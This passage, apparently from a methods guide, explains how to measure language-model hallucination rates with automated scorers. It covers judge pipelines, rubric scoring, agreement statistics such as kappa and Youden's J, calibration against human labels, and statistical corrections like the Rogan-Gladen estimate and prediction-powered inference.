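A true claim can fail the check because the search missed the evidence for it. SAFE, a widely used pipeline for checking claims, searches the web up to five times per claim and then decides from the results whether the claim is supported. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out in *HALLUHARD* that the search tool returns short excerpts instead of full pages. SAFE may therefore reject a true claim whose support is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because an excerpt is ambiguous.

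Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming. A language model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test must cite sources for its factual claims. The judge then works through the claims outside programming as follows:

1. It extracts claims that include both a citation and a statement to check.
2. It searches for the source, for up to five rounds, and stops when it has enough evidence.
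3. It opens web pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the statement.

A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. For instance, one model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, when it requires answers that don't change over time.

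Two graduate students checked more than 120 claims from 10 answers in about 10 hours. The table shows how often each judge agreed with their consensus on whether the reference was right and whether the source supported the statement.

| Comparison | Reference | Content |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard judge with people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
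| SAFE with people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Reading full sources probably helps, but its advantage over SAFE on content is only about seven claims, all from research questions. Its advantage over the OpenAI model is about four claims, so the ranking of those two is uncertain.

The benchmark's results suggest that finding a real paper is easier than describing it accurately, a difference that a single failure rate would hide. On research questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's rate of reference failures from 38.6% to 7.0% and its rate of content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%.

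These rates measure how often a model's claims lack support from the sources it cites, not how often the claims are false. GPT-5 without web search hallucinated on 92.8% of its claims about medical guidelines, but that figure can include true claims that the cited source doesn't support. It excludes false claims made without a citation.

The headline average also mixes units. In law, research and medicine, the rate is the share of claims that fail. In programming, it is the share of whole answers with at least one relevant error. Opus 4.5 with web search has rates of 33.0% in law, 29.6% in research, 29.2% in medicine and 29.0% in programming, which average to 30.2%. The medical and programming rates are nearly equal but describe quite different performance. If errors were independent, an answer with five medical claims would contain at least one hallucination 82% of the time (1 − 0.708⁵).

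### Judging with a rubric

A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, and an LLM judge decides which ones the answer meets. For a question about treating a fever, a rubric might add 5 points for listing warning signs, add 3 for advising rest and fluids, and subtract 5 for recommending antibiotics without a diagnosis. A program adds up the points. Unlike a claim pipeline, this method can penalize omissions, because an answer without warning signs doesn't earn those 5 points.

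A rubric covers only what its writer anticipated. If no criterion mentions the dose of paracetamol, an answer could recommend a hundred times the safe dose and lose no points. A judge might catch the error under a general criterion such as "the answer is medically accurate", but the result then depends on the judge's own medical knowledge.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how specific criteria affected judges' scoring of 490 pairs of correct and hallucinated medical answers. With general rubrics, stronger judges did much better than weaker ones. Detailed rubrics that named particular facts narrowed the gap. Removing the fact-checking criteria from the detailed rubrics raised the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs from 3.6% to 39%.

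### Putting known errors into answers

In their main experiment, Farrow and colleagues tested rubric scoring by inserting errors into answers. For each question, they took an answer from OpenAI's o3 and had another model introduce one error while leaving the rest almost unchanged. They used 13 types of error, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions, invented evidence and omitted steps. A program checked the size of the edit, and an LLM judge confirmed that the error was present and could matter medically. They then scored both versions with the same rubric and judge.

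Researchers know where these synthetic errors are, so they can measure sensitivity directly. With natural answers, people would first have to find all the hallucinations. Comparing each altered answer with its original also controls for style, length and general quality, which would otherwise affect a rubric score.

Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change diagnosis or treatment, so most of these errors should have lowered the score.

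On all three medical benchmarks in the study, the original answer and the version with the error most often tied. HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by clinicians, did best, with a paired AUROC of 0.599. This metric gives the original 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, so the original's win rate was only about 20 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

HealthBench Professional did little better than chance. Its rubrics average 2.16 criteria per question, compared with 11.45 for HealthBench, so they have fewer chances to cover the altered fact. Extra criteria help only if they address that fact. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Dose errors were among the least often detected, although the clinicians agreed strongly that they mattered.

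In one of two repairs they tried, Farrow and colleagues added a criterion for each known type of error, which raised detection to 90.6% for invented evidence and 61.8% for treatment errors. But this meant giving the judge the types of error to look for, and the judge often flagged real studies as invented, especially if they appeared after its training data ended.

The other repair applied a simplified version of SAFE to 380 pairs with tied rubric scores, excluding omissions. The pipeline extracted the inserted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% overall. It also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, but nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct. This is good evidence that a claim pipeline can find errors a rubric misses, but it doesn't establish the pipeline's specificity.

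Inserted errors can also be easier to detect than natural ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on hallucinations that a model was told to write and on ones that models produced without being told to. A specially trained detector found 99% of the deliberate hallucinations but only 70% and 77% of the natural ones in two other datasets, probably because it had learned signs of how the deliberate ones were made.

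An LLM judge's detection rate fell less on the two larger natural datasets. It found 87% of the written hallucinations and 86% and 82% of the natural ones in those two datasets, but only 66% in a third natural set of 100 answers. Sensitivity to inserted errors is therefore better treated as an optimistic estimate of sensitivity to natural ones.

Even so, this check would be useful in the invented test of 60 prompts, where the scorer flagged none of the 15 summaries. The researcher could insert one false detail into each summary and run the scorer again. If it still flags none, the original zero provides almost no information about the model.

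### Benchmarks made of hard cases

Most summaries are easy to label, so a benchmark can save effort by concentrating on the difficult ones. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) started with summaries by 10 models and kept groups in which popular detectors often disagreed. The final benchmark has 660 human-annotated summaries. The detectors' balanced accuracy ranged from 45% to 58%.

Those figures do not describe typical cases, because FaithBench favoured summaries on which detectors disagreed. When two yes-or-no detectors disagree, exactly one is right. If a benchmark contained only such cases, the two detectors' accuracies would add up to 100% and so average 50%, however good both were on ordinary summaries. FaithBench used five detectors and a looser rule, but this kind of selection still pushes the detectors' scores towards chance. Bao and colleagues warn that their results apply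 only to challenging samples.

The selected cases do seem hard in general, because the MiniCheck detectors, which played no part in the selection, scored only 50% to 55%. Ambiguous labels add to the difficulty. Some summaries contained "benign" hallucinations, which the source didn't support but readers would accept as true, and others were questionable. GPT-4o scored 56% in the original study, and 62.5% with a similar prompt when Tamber and colleagues left out the benign and questionable summaries and combined the annotators' labels differently. On the three other sets of summaries, it scored between 80% and 85%.

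Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge annotated examples to use when scoring a summary. The examples are nine summaries of the same article by other models, with every hallucination that human annotators marked in them. With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84.0%, compared with 68.8% for the best ordinary prompt. The judge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 consistent summaries.

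The examples probably help because models tend to make similar mistakes about the same article. The 84% therefore doesn't apply to articles that nobody has annotated. Annotation could still be worthwhile for a small test that a researcher plans to reuse. The researcher would label several models' answers to each prompt once, and the judge could use those labels to score later models.

### Judges in late 2026

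The best current judges are more accurate than those in the earlier studies, but still make many mistakes. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their own fact-checking system on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of 29,320 claims with human labels and source documents. The system's balanced accuracy was 79.5%, about the same as that of the best published model. They sell the system, but have released its verdict on every claim so that others can check the score.

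An unnamed frontier model with a single prompt scored 79.6% on 2,992 of the claims. The full system scored 80.0% on the same claims, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A good general model can thus perform about as well as a far more elaborate system, at least when the evidence is already supplied.

Long sources remain a problem for simpler scorers. Chen and colleagues found that the F1 of an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, fell from 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for sources over 5,000. Current models may do better. Hobbs and Hinson found that on full news articles, their system caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, compared with 21 for one of the smaller models it uses. Reading a summary one sentence at a time helped it isolate single wrong details. But the system rejected more supported claims than the smaller model on 10 of the 11 datasets, often because it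 was too strict about paraphrases.

Scorers with similar balanced accuracy can report very different hallucination rates. On the 2,992 claims, the frontier model caught 79.5% of unsupported claims and passed 79.7% of supported ones. The smaller model caught 67.8% and passed 89.5%, so their balanced accuracies differ by only one percentage point. If both scored a set of claims in which 10% were truly unsupported, the frontier model would flag 0.1 × 0.795 + 0.9 × 0.203 = 26% of the claims, and the smaller model would flag 0.1 × 0.678 + 0.9 × 0.105 = 16%.

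## Checking an automated scorer against human judgement

Two scorers with nearly the same balanced accuracy can give hallucination rates of 26% and 16% for the same claims. To find out which is closer to the truth, a researcher needs a calibration set, a group of outputs that both people and the scorers have labelled.

### Choosing and labelling the outputs

In the hypothetical test of 60 prompts, two people could label all 60 replies. A larger test needs a sample, but if 5% of outputs are hallucinated, a random sample of 200 would contain only about ten hallucinations, too few to estimate the scorer's sensitivity well. Inserting errors into outputs would supply more cases, but natural errors can be harder to detect than inserted ones.

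Researchers can divide the outputs into strata (groups such as prompt categories or scorer verdicts) and sample at random from each. *CrossHallu* (2026), a study of hallucination across languages and domains, sampled 180 answers this way, half of which GPT-4o had labelled as hallucinated.

If a researcher samples flagged and passed outputs separately, the combined percentages will be misleading unless the researcher weights the results to match the full set of outputs. For example, if a scorer flags 100 of 1,000 outputs and people label 50 flagged and 50 passed outputs, flagged outputs make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the full set.

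| Scorer's verdict | Hallucinated, in sample | Sound, in sample | Hallucinated, scaled up | Sound, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 10 | 80 | 20 |
| Passed | 2 | 48 | 36 | 864 |

In the sample, sensitivity seems to be 40/42, or 95%. But each passed output in the sample represents 18 outputs, while each flagged one represents two. Weighted to all 1,000 outputs, the scorer flags only 80 of 116 hallucinations, or 69%. The same weighting raises specificity from 83% to 98%.

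The annotators shouldn't see the scorer's verdict. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people's labels overlapped much more with GPT-4's after they had seen its suggestions. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found a smaller effect, with agreement falling only slightly when annotators couldn't see a model's emotion and sentiment labels. Hiding the labels made the work take about 50% longer, but that is a modest amount of extra time for a few hundred outputs. Hiding the name of the model that wrote each output adds even less work, and it stops annotators from being harder on a model they distrust.

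Two annotators should label the outputs independently, using the same definition of hallucination as the scorer, and a third person should settle any disagreements. The researcher can then report how many hallucinations the scorer flagged and missed, and how many sound outputs it flagged and passed.

### Agreement and kappa

Many studies report only the percentage of outputs on which the scorer and people agree. If 5% of outputs are hallucinated, a scorer that labels every output as hallucination-free agrees with people on 95% of them, although it never finds a hallucination.

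Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. Let p_o be the observed agreement, and p_e the agreement we would expect if the scorer and the annotator labelled outputs independently of each other, each at their usual rates. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In this case, people call 95% of outputs sound and the scorer calls 100% sound, so the agreement expected by chance is p_e = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. The observed agreement is also 0.95, so kappa is 0.

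Kappa is low for the useless scorer, but it also falls for a useful one when hallucinations are rare. The scorer in the next table always has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

| Share of outputs hallucinated | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85.0% | 0.70 |
| 20% | 88.0% | 0.65 |
| 5% | 89.5% | 0.39 |

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and instead reports raw agreement (p_o), PABAK and Gwet's AC1. Neither PABAK nor AC1 would help here, because both would give a high score to the scorer that passes everything. With two labels, PABAK is 2p_o − 1, so that scorer would get 0.90. Its AC1 would be 0.95.

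Kappa also doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* compared LLM judges with human labels on 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, of which people had marked 134 (45%) as hallucinated. Some of the judges' instructions were based on faithfulness to the reference answer and others on factual correctness. Two combinations of judge and instructions had almost the same kappa.

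| | GPT-5.4, faithfulness instructions | Llama-3-8B, factuality instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.306 | 0.303 |
| False alarms | 110 | 13 |
| Misses | 1 | 85 |
| Sensitivity | 99% | 37% |
| Specificity | 34% | 92% |
| Hallucination rate the judge would report | 81% | 21% |

Most of GPT-5.4's false alarms arose because its instructions didn't match the human labels, which were for factual correctness. When it was instructed to judge factual correctness, its kappa rose to 0.779, with 20 false alarms and 13 misses. That is close to the kappa of 0.808 between two human annotators on a subset of the study's answers.

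Sensitivity and precision (the share of flags that are right) can also be high when a scorer wrongly flags many sound cases. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a judge of AI agents' work in industrial settings had a sensitivity of 92.2% and a precision of 79.7%, but a kappa of only 0.456. Those figures, together with its 12 misses and 36 false alarms, imply that it passed only about half of the sound cases.

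Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for choosing judges by Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Neither sensitivity nor specificity changes merely because hallucinations become rarer. The paper compares two judges on 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of which violated a safety policy. Judge A had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, while judge B had 0.57 and 0.92. Judge B had the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but judge A had the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

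J is the right criterion for choosing a judge to compare models, because it is the fraction of the true difference between two models that the judge's results show. It is less suitable when a researcher will report the judge's raw rate uncorrected. Judge A flagged about 20% of the outputs and judge B about 12%, so B was closer to the true rate of 8.3%. With all four counts, a researcher can choose a judge for either purpose and correct the raw rate for that judge's errors.

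### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

Running a scorer again on the same outputs requires no human labels, but it tests only repeatability.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured repeatability and correctness separately. GPT-2 wrote 300 responses to 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Nine people scored each response from 0 to 100, and two judge models scored each one three times. The scores measured general quality, not hallucination.

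| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three scores identical | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average overscoring | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

Llama, the more repeatable judge, was further from the human scores. Disagreement among the annotators can't explain this, because the average correlation between pairs of them was 0.967. Most of Llama's error came from scoring responses too high. A researcher could subtract 23 points from every score, but Llama would still often rank the responses in the wrong order because its scores correlated poorly with the human scores.

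The judges' scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.531) than with the human scores, so agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is right. The judges' correlations with human scores were 0.592 and 0.678 on factual questions, but Llama's was only 0.026 on mathematics, so a researcher needs to check a scorer on the kind of output it will score. These were small judges, and stronger ones would surely do better.

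### Clear answers and borderline claims

LLM judges can match people almost perfectly when the question is simple and the judge has the answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, gave GPT-5-mini the reference answers to 100 trivia questions and had it grade a small Llama model's replies. The judge agreed with the majority of five annotators on 99 of the replies. The exception was an off-topic, wrong reply containing the words "I don't know", which the judge treated as a refusal and the annotators treated as an error.

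People also agree with each other on this kind of task. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators checked 17 models' replies against verified answers, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

Agreement is lower when the task is to decide whether a long source supports a claim. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, studied claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited YouTube videos. Three LLM judges read the videos' transcripts and descriptions and decided whether these supported the claims. Two people then checked samples of the verdicts.

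| Agreement with | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 (102 claims) | 80.4% | 82.4% | 90.2% |
| Annotator 2 (101 claims) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 95.0% |

GPT-5.2 would look like a mediocre judge if it were checked only against annotator 1, and a very good one if it were checked only against annotator 2. Much of the difference came from 12 claims that GPT-5.2 flagged and annotator 1 accepted. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello think the judge was stricter about claims that overstate what a video says. But the two annotators labelled different sets of claims, so the gap might come from the claims rather than the annotators. They agreed on 43 of the 49 claims that both labelled.

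GPT-5.2 and Grok again had similar agreement with the human labels but tended to make opposite errors. Against annotator 1, GPT-5.2 had 12 false alarms and 6 misses, while Grok had 6 false alarms and 14 misses. Across all 11,943 claims, GPT-5.2 flagged roughly two to three times as many as Grok.

Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 unsupported claims that annotator 2 found. This isn't good evidence of perfect sensitivity, because Gemini had flagged half the claims in the sample but only about 5% of all claims. If 2% of the claims it passed were unsupported, a sample of 50 passed claims would still contain no misses about a third of the time (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36), but Gemini's sensitivity over the full set would be only about 70%.

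Agreement between people gives some idea of how much to expect from a judge. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), an expert labelled 320 replies to users who disagreed with a model, and a second expert independently labelled 100 of them. The judge's kappa with the first expert on what became of the disputed claim was only 0.52, but the two experts' kappa was just 0.54. A better judge wouldn't necessarily have scored much higher, because the labels were uncertain.

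### Re-examining only the disputes

When a scorer and a human label disagree, the human label may be wrong. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, looked for such errors in two sets of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check every summary, then collected the summaries where the two models and the original label did not all agree. Two of the researchers re-examined all 41 disputes in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

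The summary was judged to be hallucinated in 83% of the QAGS-C disputes and 73% of the SummEval disputes. With the new labels, accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% for Gemini and from 86.0% to 90.2% for GPT.

This procedure can raise a scorer's accuracy even when the new labels are no better than the old ones, although some of the original labels were probably wrong. Suppose a scorer is right about 80% of outputs, the human labels are right about 90%, and their errors are independent. The scorer and the labels then agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of outputs and disagree on 26%.

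- A perfect adjudicator would side with the scorer on 8% of outputs, raising its measured accuracy to 82%. This is slightly too high, because on another 2% the scorer and the label are both wrong, and nobody checks those.
- An adjudicator who tossed a coin would side with the scorer in half the disputes, raising its measured accuracy to 87%.

Rechecking human labels only where one scorer disagrees with them can raise that scorer's measured accuracy but can't lower it. Rechecking labels where either of two scorers disagrees can lower one scorer's accuracy, but it misses any error that both scorers share with the original label, so that error still counts as correct.

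Atasoy and colleagues' adjudicators also saw the original label and each model's reasons, including the words it considered hallucinated. They were willing to overrule a model, siding with GPT in only one of the 12 QAGS-C cases where it alone disagreed with the label. But in all 20 QAGS-C disputes where one model found a hallucination and the other didn't, they decided that there was one. All 20 summaries may have contained hallucinations, but the adjudicators may also have found it hard to dismiss a marked phrase with a reason attached. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations can influence adjudicators.

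Medical researchers know this problem from evaluating laboratory tests, where they call the practice discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* shows that the practice usually makes the new test look better than it is. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives special attention to discrepant resolution in its discussion of inappropriate practices.

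The remedy is to have the adjudicator also re-examine a random sample of the undisputed cases, without seeing any earlier verdict. In the example, this would show that some of the agreed labels were wrong and let the researcher estimate how many.

### Label noise in TRIVIA+

Chen and colleagues took more care than most to get reliable labels for TRIVIA+, a benchmark they presented at the ACL conference in July 2026. It has 3,224 answers by three models to questions about supplied texts, some very long. Annotators went through two rounds of training and labelled each sentence. For the first third of the data, two people read each answer, and up to four more joined if they disagreed. For the rest, Chen and colleagues dropped the weakest annotators and used three people per answer.

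A trained annotator alone was right only about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been at least 0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²) = 92%, so the annotators probably tended to make mistakes on the same difficult sentences. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several annotators, was 0.46.

Chen and colleagues count an answer as unfaithful if any sentence in it is unfaithful. This rule follows from their definition, but it makes long answers more vulnerable to labelling errors. If annotators wrongly flag 3% of faithful sentences, and these errors are independent, a faithful ten-sentence answer has a 26% chance of being marked unfaithful (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

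TRIVIA+ also includes deliberately worse labels, so readers can see how label errors affect a scorer's apparent accuracy. The table shows two scorers, an LLM judge given three examples and a smaller model trained on labelled answers.

| Labels used for the test | Accuracy of judge with examples | Accuracy of trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Best human labels | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| One or more dissenting annotators' labels put back | 71.6% | 71.6% |
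| Individual dissenting labels put back at random | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| Labels flipped at random | 65.6% | 60.5% |
| Labels from an LLM judge | 93.0% | 68.5% |

In each of the three middle rows, 15% of the labels are changed, which makes both scorers look worse than they are. The LLM's labels instead raise the measured accuracy of the judge with examples by 19 points, although about a quarter of those labels are wrong. The LLM produced them using the same basic prompt without the examples, so the comparison mostly measures agreement between two versions of one judge. A researcher who replaces human labels with an LLM's to save money can therefore measure nearly perfect accuracy for a mediocre judge.

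### Whether experts have to agree

Careful annotators can disagree without either making an error. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reviews research in which disagreement often reflects an ambiguous text or another reasonable interpretation, which a majority label hides. *Beyond Final Answers* gives an example from hallucination, where two qualified reviewers may reasonably differ on whether a claim is a fabrication or a faulty inference. It is harder to agree on the category of an error than on whether there is one. If experts split evenly on an output, we learn little about the scorer by marking it wrong for choosing either side.

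One reason to give each output a single label is practical, since calculating a hallucination rate requires a decision about every output. Many disagreements between annotators are also plain mistakes, such as overlooking a sentence in a long document, and it makes little sense to preserve those as differences of opinion. In *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), the two annotators for each language had an average kappa of 0.83 and resolved their disagreements by reviewing them together.

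Combining human labels changes the measured agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), models agreed more with the majority label of three human coders than with individual coders, by an average of 0.08 on a scale similar to kappa. Part of that gain is legitimate, because a majority vote removes some individual mistakes. But it isn't fair to conclude that a judge is better than a person just because it agrees with a majority label more than two single annotators agree with each other.

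Researchers can choose one final label per reply for the main result and still keep the original labels. Suppose two people label the 60 replies in the invented test, agree that 16 are hallucinated and 38 are sound, and disagree about six. An adjudicator's decisions on those six produce a single hallucination rate, but readers should also know that it could have been anywhere from 27% to 37%. If the adjudicator records which of the six disagreements were oversights and which were real ambiguities, the researchers can correct the oversights and rewrite the definition to cover the ambiguities before the next test.

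## Correcting a hallucination rate for the scorer's errors

A scorer's false alarms and misses rarely cancel exactly, but a researcher who knows the scorer's sensitivity and specificity can estimate the true hallucination rate from the flagged rate.

### Working back from the flagged rate

Let h be the true hallucination rate, Se the scorer's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. Hallucinations make up a share h of all outputs, and the scorer flags a share Se of them. Sound outputs make up the remaining 1 − h, and the scorer wrongly flags a share 1 − Sp of those. The expected flagged rate p is therefore

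p = h·Se + (1 − h)(1 − Sp).

Solving for h gives

h = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimate, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 0 when the scorer does no better than chance, and the formula is then undefined.

Suppose the researcher with the invented test of 60 prompts also has a calibration set of 100 outputs that people have labelled. The scorer flags 34 of the 40 hallucinations in it and passes 54 of the 60 sound outputs, so its sensitivity is 0.85, its specificity is 0.90 and its J is 0.75. In the test itself it flagged 18 of 60 replies, or 30%. The corrected rate is

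h = (0.30 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.75 ≈ 0.27.

The same correction applied to each category gives the following rates.

| Category | Flagged | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| False-premise questions | 60% | 67% |
| Requests for sources | 40% | 40% |
| Ordinary factual questions | 20% | 13% |
| Summaries | 0% | −13% |
| All categories | 30% | 27% |

The correction leaves a rate of 40% unchanged because this scorer's false alarms and misses are then each 6% of outputs and cancel out. Below 40%, false alarms outnumber misses, so the flagged rate is too high, and above 40% it is too low. The correction also widens gaps between categories, so a 20-point gap becomes 27 points.

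Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same estimate for LLM judges, but they estimate accuracy, so "correct" is their positive class. This swaps sensitivity and specificity. Their sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which is specificity when hallucination is the positive class, and their specificity is sensitivity in that case. Either convention gives the same result if used consistently. The scorer passed 70% of the replies, so the estimated accuracy is (0.70 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 73%, which leaves 27% hallucinated. A researcher who mixes the conventions and enters the 30% flagged rate into the accuracy formula would get 20%.

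### How precise the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is uncertain because the test is a sample and because the calibration set gives only estimates of sensitivity and specificity. In Lee and colleagues' formula, adapted to hallucinations, the variance is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − h)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/a + h²·Se(1 − Se)/b] / J²,

where n is the number of test replies, and a and b are the numbers of sound and hallucinated outputs in the calibration set. For the invented test, the three terms in the brackets are 0.0035, 0.0008 and 0.0002. Dividing their sum by 0.75² and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.09, so a simple 95% interval runs from about 9% to 44%.

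That simple interval can be unreliable with small samples. Lee and colleagues therefore add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each of the two calibration counts, and about two of each to the test count, then shift the interval's centre slightly. Their interval runs from 9% to 46%.

Over three-quarters of the uncertainty before dividing by J² comes from having only 60 replies. Even an unlimited calibration set would only narrow the simple interval to 11%–42%.

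Labeling the 60 replies by hand would be less work and more informative. If the labelers found 16 hallucinations, a simple interval would run from 15% to 38%, with no scorer error to correct. For a single test of this size, the correction makes sense mainly if the calibration set already exists or the researcher plans to use the scorer again.

The same choice arises in large tests. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human labels to calibrate a judge, which then scores unlimited outputs, with using them to estimate the rate directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, it can give the more precise estimate only if both exceed about 85%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of people's preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

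### How many calibration labels to collect

In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers, rejects 70% of wrong ones, and accepts 30% of the answers in a very large test. About 200 calibration labels then narrow the interval to less than 10 percentage points.

The interval in this example is unusually narrow. The judge accepted no more than the 30% of answers it would accept if all of them were wrong, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the method cuts off the half of the interval below zero. Even then, their formula gives a width of about 13 points with 100 labels of each kind. If the judge had accepted half the answers, the width would be about 21 points. In their trials on Chatbot Arena, the average widths were between 18 and 27 points. A researcher who wants a precise rate will probably need several hundred labels.

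The mix of labels matters too. When hallucinations are rare, most of the calibration labels should go to sound outputs, because even a small mistake about specificity changes the estimated number of false alarms a lot. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the best ratio of hallucinated to sound outputs, which is

(flagged rate / passed rate) × √(miss rate / false-alarm rate).

For the invented test, this ratio is (0.30 / 0.70) × √(0.15 / 0.10) ≈ 0.52, or about 34 hallucinated outputs and 66 sound ones in a set of 100. The researcher's split of 40 and 60 is close to that. Since nobody knows the scorer's error rates in advance, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten outputs of each kind.

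### Categories with no flags

The formula correctly gives −13% for summaries, even though a true rate can't be negative. A scorer with 90% specificity would wrongly flag 1.5 of 15 sound summaries on average. The scorer flagged none, so subtracting the expected false alarms leaves a negative number.

This could be luck, since the scorer would pass all 15 sound summaries about 21% of the time (0.9¹⁵). Specificity may also be higher for summaries than for the outputs in the calibration set.

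A common remedy is to report zero instead of a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, does this whenever the flagged rate is below the false-alarm rate. A reported zero still needs an interval. When the scorer flags none of 15 replies, Lee and colleagues' interval runs from zero to about 19%. Replacing negative rates with zero can also distort an average. If the summaries count as 0% instead of −13%, the mean corrected rate across the four categories rises from 27% to 30%.

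Even the upper limit of 19% assumes that the scorer catches 85% of the hallucinations in summaries. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a much less sensitive judge, which checks AI agents that handle transactions. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so no correction could recover the true rate. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the paper calculates a true rate of 29% to 56%, depending on the assumed error rates. The paper presents this range only as a rough illustration, because it measured sensitivity for patterns of failure, not for individual turns in a conversation.

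### Rare hallucinations

When hallucinations are rare, even a very specific scorer produces mostly false positives. Suppose 0.5% of 10,000 outputs are hallucinated, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 98%. It flags about 42 of the 50 hallucinations and 199 of the other 9,950 outputs. About four in five flags are false, and the flagged rate is 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate. Perfect sensitivity would hardly help, because the scorer would still flag those 199 outputs along with the 50 hallucinations.

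The Rogan-Gladen estimate recovers the 0.5% if the researcher knows the specificity exactly. If the calibration set gives a specificity of 98.5%, the estimate is 1.1%, and at 97.5% it is negative. With 1,000 sound outputs in the calibration set, the standard error of the specificity would be 0.44 percentage points, almost as large as the hallucination rate itself. It would be better for people to read all of the roughly 241 flagged outputs, which removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed hallucinations to estimate.

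Ravikumar (2026) ran into this problem in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* Four language models recommended films, toys and local businesses, and an LLM judge flagged titles that weren't in the catalogue. The judge flagged between 0.6% and 2.7% of each model's film recommendations, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate was negative for three of the four models.

Ravikumar attributes the negative estimates to having only three hallucinated films in the calibration set, but the published figures point to a different cause. The judge wrongly flagged one of the 40 real films, a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, and three of the four flagged rates were lower than that. If the judge had got that one film right, none of the estimates would have been negative.

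For toys, where hallucinations were common, the correction gave usable results. It widened the range across the four models from 49%–61% to 44%–65%.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference corrects a hallucination rate without estimating the scorer's sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the test outputs, and the researcher subtracts the human rate from the scorer's flagged rate in that sample. Subtracting this difference from the flagged rate for the unlabelled outputs gives the corrected estimate.

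Suppose a larger test has 1,100 outputs, and people label 100 of them at random. They find 25 hallucinations, while the scorer flags 28 of the same 100 outputs (21 of the hallucinations and 7 sound outputs). The scorer's rate is therefore 3 percentage points too high in this sample. If it flags 30% of the other 1,000 outputs, the corrected rate is 30% − 3% = 27%.

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human rate and uses the scorer to adjust it:

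human rate + λ × (flagged rate in unlabelled outputs − flagged rate in labelled outputs).

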